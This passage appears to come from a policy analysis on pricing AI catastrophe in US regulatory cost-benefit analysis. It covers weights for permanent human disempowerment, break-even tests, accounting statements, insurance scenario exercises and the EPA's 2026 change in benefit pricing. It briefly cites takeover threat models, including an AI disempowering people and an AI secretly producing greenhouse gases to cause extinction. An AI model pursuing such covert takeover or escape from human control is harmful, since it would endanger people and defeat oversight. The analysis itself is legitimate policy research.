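| 0.034 | Prison rape, survey method | $2.0 trillion |
| 0.105 | Serious injury | $2.2 trillion |
| 0.5 | Illustration | $3.3 trillion |
| 0.593 | Critical injury | $3.5 trillion |
| 1 | As bad as death | $4.7 trillion |

The benefit at *w* = 1 is 2.5 times the benefit at *w* = 0. For this rule, the weight matters less than the choice between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates. The weight matters much more if extinction is a smaller share of the 5%. With extinction at 10% of the total, the benefit is $0.47 trillion at *w* = 0, $2.6 trillion at 0.5 and $4.7 trillion at 1. With extinction at 80%, the benefit is $3.7 trillion even at *w* = 0. If the agency thinks that disempowerment is as bad as death, as Jones's model in effect assumes, it does not need to know the split between extinction and disempowerment.

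The weight matters most when a rule affects only one of the two outcomes. A rule that required companies and agencies to keep people in charge of certain decisions might cut the chance of gradual disempowerment by 0.1 percentage points without changing the chance of sudden extinction. The rule would be worth $2.3 trillion at *w* = 0.5 and nothing at *w* = 0.

Discounting may reduce these sums considerably, since a slow loss of influence could take decades. At *w* = 0.5, the disempowerment part of the original example is worth $1.4 trillion. If people lost control only after 50 years, that part's present value would be about $320 billion at a 3% discount rate and $47 billion at 7%.

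Permanence, however, increases the loss, because people born after a permanent loss of control would live under it too. Unlike the people whom extinction would prevent from existing, they would be actual US citizens and residents, so an agency can count them without deciding whether someone who never exists can lose anything. If each new birth carried the same weight of 0.5, the loss to later generations would add about $490 billion to the example at a 3% discount rate, measured at the date of the loss.

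### Objections to choosing a weight

Some critics would say the concept is too vague to price. Even Sienicki and Sienicki's stricter definition requires judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Permanence would also be hard to prove, because a regime that had lasted fifty years might still fall. Benthall calls humanity volatile, diverse and resilient, and suggests studying the history of how people have dominated one another before estimating how far AI could dominate people.

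These are good reasons for doubting the probability of permanent disempowerment, and an agency should lower its estimate if it finds them convincing. They are weaker reasons for valuing the event at zero once it has happened. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would make the process easier to observe, such as the share of GDP that goes to AI systems, the share of major company decisions made by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. These could help an agency judge whether a rule was working, though they would not measure how bad the loss was.

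Another objection is that the survivors might live well. In relative disempowerment, people could enjoy rapid economic growth, less crime and more efficient public services. The logarithmic model of spending used earlier for large risks gives a rough idea of how far this prosperity could make up for lost control. In that model, doubling a person's lifetime spending is worth about 15% of the value of staying alive, so it would cancel a weight of 0.15. To cancel a weight of 0.5, lifetime spending would have to rise nearly tenfold.

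But the added prosperity counts against the loss only if people could not have had it while keeping control. If a rule would prevent disempowerment by slowing economic growth, the analyst should enter the lost growth as a cost.

Experience supports a weight well below 1 for the milder cases, since many people have lived under governments they could not remove and still found their lives worth living. But others have risked death to change their government. Someone who accepts a 10% chance of dying for a certain escape from subjugation must value that escape at least a tenth as much as their own life. This is only a rough guide, because rebels are not typical and often act for their children or their country as well as themselves.

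The strongest objection is political. Nobody has measured *w*, and raising it from 0 to 0.5 adds $1.4 trillion to the example, so an official could choose a high weight to support a strict AI rule or a low weight to oppose one, and present the result as economics. Some critics reject pricing harms of this kind at all. When the Justice Department issued its prison rape rule, the Center for Progressive Reform republished a post from Georgetown's law faculty blog that called the decision to apply cost-benefit analysis to such measures "bizarre and unfortunate". Someone who objects to pricing a right would probably object even more to pricing self-government.

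Leaving disempowerment out of the total is still a judgement about its value, because the result is the same as setting *w* = 0. That choice favours rules that prevent deaths over rules that keep people in control, and readers of the total cannot see that anyone made it. Officials can still describe the unpriced loss in words beside the total. Agencies already use values that rest partly on political decisions, such as the single value of a statistical life (VSL) for people of every age.

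This reply shows that a weight of zero needs a defence, but it does not support any particular positive weight. An agency can avoid choosing one by calculating the weight at which a rule breaks even. Suppose a $10 billion rule cuts the chance of permanent disempowerment by 0.001 percentage points but does not affect the risk of extinction. Before discounting, it breaks even if *w* is 0.21. If the cut is 0.01 points, the break-even weight is about 0.02, which is lower than the 3.4% of a VSL that the Justice Department's survey method gave for a rape. Officials would then have to say whether permanently losing control of their country's future is at least a fiftieth as bad for each American as dying. They could disagree about that openly, although the size of the cut would still be a guess.

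## The case against a single endpoint

An agency can issue a rule without combining the outcomes into a single total, even if it cannot agree on a death-equivalent weight for disempowerment or on whether to count people who will never be born. Supporters of this approach disagree about what should replace the total. Some would list several outcomes side by side, and some would calculate only the smallest benefit that would cover the rule's costs. Others think nobody should put a probability on such events at all.

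### Several outcomes in one statement

An agency could report several endpoints without any change to official guidance. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, an agency's analysis of a major rule must include an accounting statement, which is a standard table of costs and benefits. The table should appear prominently and give totals at both the 3% and 7% discount rates, according to OMB's FAQ, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The Circular's form has separate rows for benefits the agency has priced, benefits it has counted but not priced, and benefits it can only describe.

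Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the AI risk that the 2022 tournament's superforecasters expected, at every level of severity. Its benefits might appear like this:

| Outcome | Treatment | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| American deaths avoided | Priced | $35 billion to $132 billion a year |
| Extinction | Counted | Chance by 2100 falls by 0.038 percentage points |
| Births that extinction would prevent | Counted | About 1,400 expected births for each year after the disaster |
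| Permanent disempowerment | Described | No published probability |
| Loss of humanity's long-term prospects | Described | Explanation in words |

The first row spreads 190,000 to 724,000 expected deaths evenly over 75 years, so the yearly figure is the same at both discount rates. The first row already includes the deaths in an extinction, so officials should not price the second row and add it to the first. The second row shows where the births in the third come from.

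In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI systems already estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of several sizes, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Harford likes the range because people can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones. This is an advantage over asking only about extinction, but a forecaster with a good record on thousand-death accidents could still be badly wrong about a billion deaths.

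An old worry about this format is that officials will ignore any row without a dollar value. In its draft of the 2003 circular, OMB warned agencies not to use effects they could not quantify as "trump cards", especially where the priced net benefits overwhelmingly favoured one option. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, this seemed to mean that an agency had to show net benefits in dollars before it could consider unpriced effects, and could then use them only to choose between options with similar totals.

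For most AI rules, the row for deaths would be large enough to make this harmless. It would matter for a rule aimed only at gradual disempowerment, because the first three rows would be empty and the whole case for the rule would depend on the descriptions.

### How small a benefit is enough

Break-even analysis works backwards from a rule's cost to the risk reduction that would justify it. A $1 billion rule costs each American about $2.94. At a value of a statistical life of $13.7 million, a person would pay that much to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 4.7 million. The rule therefore breaks even if it cuts the chance that a disaster kills every American by 1 in 4.7 million. If the disaster would otherwise come in thirty years and the agency discounts at 7%, the required cut rises to about 1 in 610,000.

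Because this bar is so low, the rule's defenders no longer have to say whose forecast is right, and officials whose risk estimates differ by a factor of a thousand could all support the same inexpensive rule. To pay for itself without discounting, the rule needs to remove only 1/18,000 of the extinction risk that the superforecasters expected by 2100, or 1/140,000 of the AI experts' figure. If the true risk were one in a million, far below either group's estimate, the rule would still pay for itself by removing about a fifth of it.

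Critics worry that almost any rule would pass a cost-benefit test if extinction were the outcome priced. *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, warns that the prospect of extinction can make nearly any expense look acceptable. As a model of discipline, it cites the scientists on what became the Manhattan Project, who asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

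The example supports both sides. The physicists checked a frightening possibility instead of simply accepting it, but they did so before the test. They had a theory that could rule out the disaster. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI, so an agency that required one before acting would never act.

A stronger complaint from the critics is that nobody could measure the difference between a rule that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 4.7 million and one that raises it by the same amount. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a rule does any good.

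An agency can make the test more demanding by applying it to all its AI rules together, because they cannot remove more than the whole risk. Eliminating the 0.38% chance of extinction that superforecasters estimate is worth about $17.7 trillion before discounting. Eliminating a 0.01% chance is worth $466 billion, and eliminating a one-in-a-million chance is worth $4.7 billion. A sceptic who holds the last estimate could accept the first $1 billion rule and consistently reject the fifth, because five such rules would cost more than eliminating the risk is worth.

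### Doing without probabilities

Some critics think these ceilings are meaningless because the probabilities behind them are guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that forecasting is generally useful but argue that forecasts of AI extinction do not come from any validated model or method. They also object on democratic grounds that a government imposing costly restrictions must be able to explain its reasons to the public, and that "an expert thinks it's 10%" is not an adequate explanation unless the expert can justify the number.

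The range of estimates adds to the case against a single endpoint. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* imagines cardiologists who study the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Patients would doubt the doctors before they concluded that the case was hard. Some AI risk figures may not be meant as estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. An analyst who multiplied that 10% by the dollar value of all American lives would get an expected loss of $466 trillion.

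However, an unknown probability is not necessarily low, and a government that ignores a danger because it cannot measure it is in practice treating the probability as zero. In *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist distinguishes, as economists do, between risk, where past cases supply the odds, and uncertainty, where there are no past cases. Extinction falls under uncertainty, so the percentages express people's confidence. It is still worth discussing because so much is at stake.

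An agency could also report a range instead of one probability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a method called Belief and Plausibility in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. In the mathematical theory behind these terms, belief measures how far the evidence supports an outcome, and plausibility measures how far the evidence fails to rule it out. Suppose an analyst's evidence gives 0.1% support to extinction and 95% to survival, with the other 4.9% undecided. The belief in extinction is then 0.1% and its plausibility is 5%. A rule that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth between $466 billion and $23 trillion before discounting. The range reflects the uncertainty in the evidence, and the benefits would exceed the cost of a $1 billion rule at either end.

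Two long-standing critics of environmental doom predictions object to the focus on extinction as well as to the probabilities. In an essay in the Breakthrough Institute's magazine, Breakthrough Journal, they write that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI even if it never acts on its own. But they think the safety debate has put too much effort into far-fetched routes to extinction. They cite a 2025 RAND study that looked for ways AI could kill everyone. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads to do that, although such a war might kill billions. It found it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by deliberately heating the climate, because the AI might secretly make large amounts of potent greenhouse gases. The essayists ask why an AI able to take over that much industry could not also make more warheads.

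They call an AI-triggered nuclear war unthinkable even if people survive it, which is a good reason not to price extinction alone. But the benefit formula can easily include billions of deaths, so their example supports using a full severity curve at least as well as it supports abandoning numerical estimates. They also want analysts to examine the actual pathways to disaster, which an agency would have to do anyway to estimate how much a rule reduces the risk.

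Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who ran OIRA under President Obama, draws nearly the opposite lesson from missing probabilities. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he defends a limited use of the maximin rule, under which a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. He thinks agencies should normally rely on expected values, but he considers maximin reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic and the cost of avoiding it is not too high.

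An inexpensive AI rule might meet those conditions, but it is hard to decide which worst cases to consider. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments do not worry much about extinction by alien invasion, and the only reason not to guard against it is a judgement that it is very unlikely. Officials who use maximin therefore still rely on rough probabilities to decide which outcomes to include. They also cannot use maximin to choose between a rule that guards against extinction and one that guards against permanent subjugation until they decide which outcome is worse, and that decision is the same problem as choosing an endpoint.

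### Pricing one scenario at a time

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts face a problem before they estimate any probabilities, because they cannot list all the disasters that advanced AI might cause and tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. It proposes generating and refining detailed disaster scenarios alongside the numerical work.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the government run an exercise for AI catastrophes modelled on one in the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Under that programme, which Congress set up after the attacks of September 11, the government and private insurers share the losses from large attacks. Each year the Treasury Department describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them.

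The Treasury began these "data calls" in 2016 and made them compulsory the next year for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate their total losses, then work out how much would fall within their deductibles and how much the federal government would pay. The whole insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

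These estimates cover economic losses, property damage and disability claims. They measure what insurers and the government would pay under existing policies, so they count a death only through the claims it produces, which may total far less than a VSL. They exclude losses to people without a relevant policy. Insurers also cannot estimate the cost of extinction, which would leave no claimants, or of a gradual loss of political control, which no policy covers. The estimates would therefore provide the smaller entries in an accounting statement but not the largest.

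Even the smaller entries would be harder to fill than they are for terrorism, because insurers have barely begun to price AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from ordinary policies that do not mention it, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways losses could build up across several kinds of insurance at once.

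The dollar estimates so far come from interested parties. The underwriting company puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, with trillions more in wider economic losses, though some people in the industry see its warnings as marketing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet could do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". A security executive quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* called the idea far-fetched.

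These loss estimates are rough, but they make break-even analysis much more demanding. The table shows how much a $1 billion rule would have to reduce the probability of each event to break even, before discounting. The nuclear entry is based on one modelled terrorist attack that Carpenter and colleagues cite, with losses of more than $240 billion.

| Event the rule makes less likely | Loss if it happens | Cut needed to break even |
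|---|---|---|
| Death of every American | $4.66 quadrillion | 1 in 4.7 million |
| Death of a tenth of Americans | $466 trillion | 1 in 466,000 |
| Attack on nuclear power plants | $240 billion | 1 in 240 |
| AI catastrophe, direct damage only | $100 billion | 1 in 100 |
| One accident that kills 50 people | $685 million | More than certain prevention |

If an agency can show that its rule passes on the $100 billion event, it does not need extinction to justify the cost. Opponents who reject every forecast of doom would then have to argue about a disaster with recognisable precedents. A rule that passes only in the first two rows depends entirely on events nobody has observed. Officials would learn more from seeing where a rule stops passing than from any single row.

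Carpenter and colleagues expect the objection that AI disasters might be far larger than terrorist attacks and might trigger one another. They reply that insurers already model bioweapons and massive cyberattacks, whatever the cause, and that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001. They also think underwriting would temper exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That is doubtful under the current data call, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers estimate only the loss if it happens. Their expertise therefore informs estimates of the size of the loss but not its probability.

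### What happened when the EPA stopped pricing

A recent decision by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a test of what happens to benefits that an agency doesn't price. For decades, the EPA put dollar values on the deaths that cleaner air prevents. Over that time, reductions in ozone and fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across) accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulations. In a rule on emissions from stationary combustion turbines issued on 15 January 2026, the EPA stopped pricing the benefits of reducing these pollutants.

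The EPA explained that its past analyses had not properly described the uncertainty, and that single estimates led the public to think the agency understood the effects better than it did. It was not confident enough to price the effects until its modelling improved. It particularly doubted the benefits from cutting particles below the national air quality standard, and it objected to counting reductions in pollutants that a rule did not target.

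In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report for the research institute Resources for the Future, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) answer that the EPA had reported uncertainty all along. Its software produces a range of probable values for each health effect, and the agency had once surveyed experts to measure how uncertain they were about the link between particles and deaths. They also find that the EPA treated costs differently. Its analysis of the turbine rule discusses cost uncertainty in six lines, with no figures, yet still states the costs in dollars.

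The defence of the fine-particle estimates does not apply to AI. Federal science agencies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars studying how fine particles affect health, and repeated expert reviews have concluded that the particles cause early deaths. Forecasts of AI extinction have no comparable research or expert review behind them. If every agency adopted the EPA's standard of confidence, none could price an AI catastrophe.

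The complaint about unequal treatment does apply to AI rules. The cost of an AI rule would also be uncertain, since it depends on how fast the industry grows and what developers would have done anyway. An agency that entered a dollar cost and left the benefit blank would be hiding the uncertainty in the cost while treating the uncertainty in the benefit as a reason to give no figure. Hubbell and Krupnick describe a better precedent from the EPA. When two major studies gave different death rates from particles, the EPA published both results and told readers not to average them, because it did not know which was more likely to be right. An agency could present the superforecasters' and AI experts' figures the same way.

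The EPA's defenders reply that critics have misunderstood what changed. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to base turbine standards on the best proven technology, taking cost into account. The agency does not weigh that cost against the dollar value of better health, and the Biden administration's EPA had said the same about its own turbine proposal. The new EPA also still counts emissions, and estimated that the rule would cut nitrogen oxides by 15 to 296 tons in 2032.

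This is a fair answer to the newspaper headline that the EPA now values a human life at zero dollars, and the turbine rule's benefits were probably small anyway. It is less convincing for a large rule. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths a year by 2032. It estimated net benefits of up to $46 billion and as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent, which implies a cost of roughly $600 million. If the agency had put a dollar value only on the cost, readers would have had to compare $600 million with a quantity of pollution.

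A count of emissions is also more useful than a comparable count for AI would be. When the official total omits the benefit of fewer deaths, outside economists can still estimate it from the tons using published research. An AI agency might count the models it tested or the vulnerabilities it found, but nobody could convert those numbers into a change in the chance of catastrophe.

Experts in regulation did not readily defend the change. *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), which introduces essays by three of them in The Regulatory Review, concludes that the EPA had in effect decided not to give these benefits any monetary value. One of the three, Susan Dudley, who had criticised the Biden administration's revision of Circular A-4, faults the EPA for failing to reform its methods of calculating benefits from reducing particles.

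### Zero values and missing data

Courts have sometimes objected when an agency left out a benefit because it was hard to measure. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the Ninth Circuit appeals court reviewed fuel economy standards for light trucks. The agency had declined to price the reduction in carbon emissions because published estimates of its value varied widely. The court found this arbitrary because the value was certainly not zero and the agency had priced other uncertain effects of the same rule.

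Someone challenging a weak AI rule could make a similar argument. Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary far more than the carbon values did, but even sceptics usually put it above zero. An agency could reply that the carbon case concerned the size of a harm that scientists agreed was occurring, while experts dispute whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all. The outcome would also depend on the statute behind the rule. The highway agency had used a cost-benefit calculation to set its standards, so a missing benefit could change the result. But the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1973 that the Clean Air Act did not require the EPA to do a quantified cost-benefit analysis when setting standards like those for turbines.

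The Department of Transportation issued a rule on 27 April 2026 that includes a procedure for missing evidence, National Law Review reports. The department's agencies must either prepare a cost-benefit analysis or explain why a rule's expected impact or the safety need makes one unnecessary. They must also explain why the rule's benefits outweigh its costs, or why it is justified even though they do not. If no studies or data exist to quantify a rule's economic effects, the agency should commission them unless an urgent and compelling safety need calls for immediate action.

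This rule binds only the Transportation Department, which might regulate AI in cars, aircraft or railways. But it suggests a sensible way to handle the empty rows in the accounting statement, since an agency could commission the missing forecasts for very little compared with the cost of a major rule. The exception for urgent needs is also sensible, but an agency could abuse it because almost any warning about AI can sound urgent.

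### Choosing without a total

Keeping the outcomes separate lets an agency report each forecast beside the event it describes, and officials who disagree about disempowerment can still agree about the deaths. The agency also avoids presenting an invented weight as an economic finding. But it gives up a direct way to compare rules, and officials choosing between rules still weigh the outcomes against one another, even if no one writes the weights down.

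Suppose an agency can adopt only one of two rules. Rule A prevents 100,000 expected deaths. Rule B prevents 40,000 and also lowers the chance of permanent disempowerment by 0.06 percentage points, which spares an expected 204,000 Americans from it. If officials choose B, they have treated one person's disempowerment as at least 0.29 times as bad as a death. The next year, they must choose between rule C, which prevents 30,000 expected deaths, and rule D, which spares another expected 204,000 people from disempowerment. If they choose C, they have treated disempowerment as at most 0.15 times as bad as a death.

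Each decision looks reasonable alone, but together B and C prevent 70,000 deaths, while A and D would have prevented 100,000. Either pair spares 204,000 people from disempowerment. If the rules cost the same, the inconsistency leads to 30,000 more expected deaths.

A single total would have prevented this mistake, but only by forcing the agency to commit to a weight that nobody has measured. Going without a total may also matter less now than it once did. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes the 2025 ten-for-one order as effectively replacing the comparison of benefits with costs by a comparison of costs with cost savings. An agency that still wants to be consistent can publish the separate outcomes alongside the weight each decision implies, and check its next decision against that weight.
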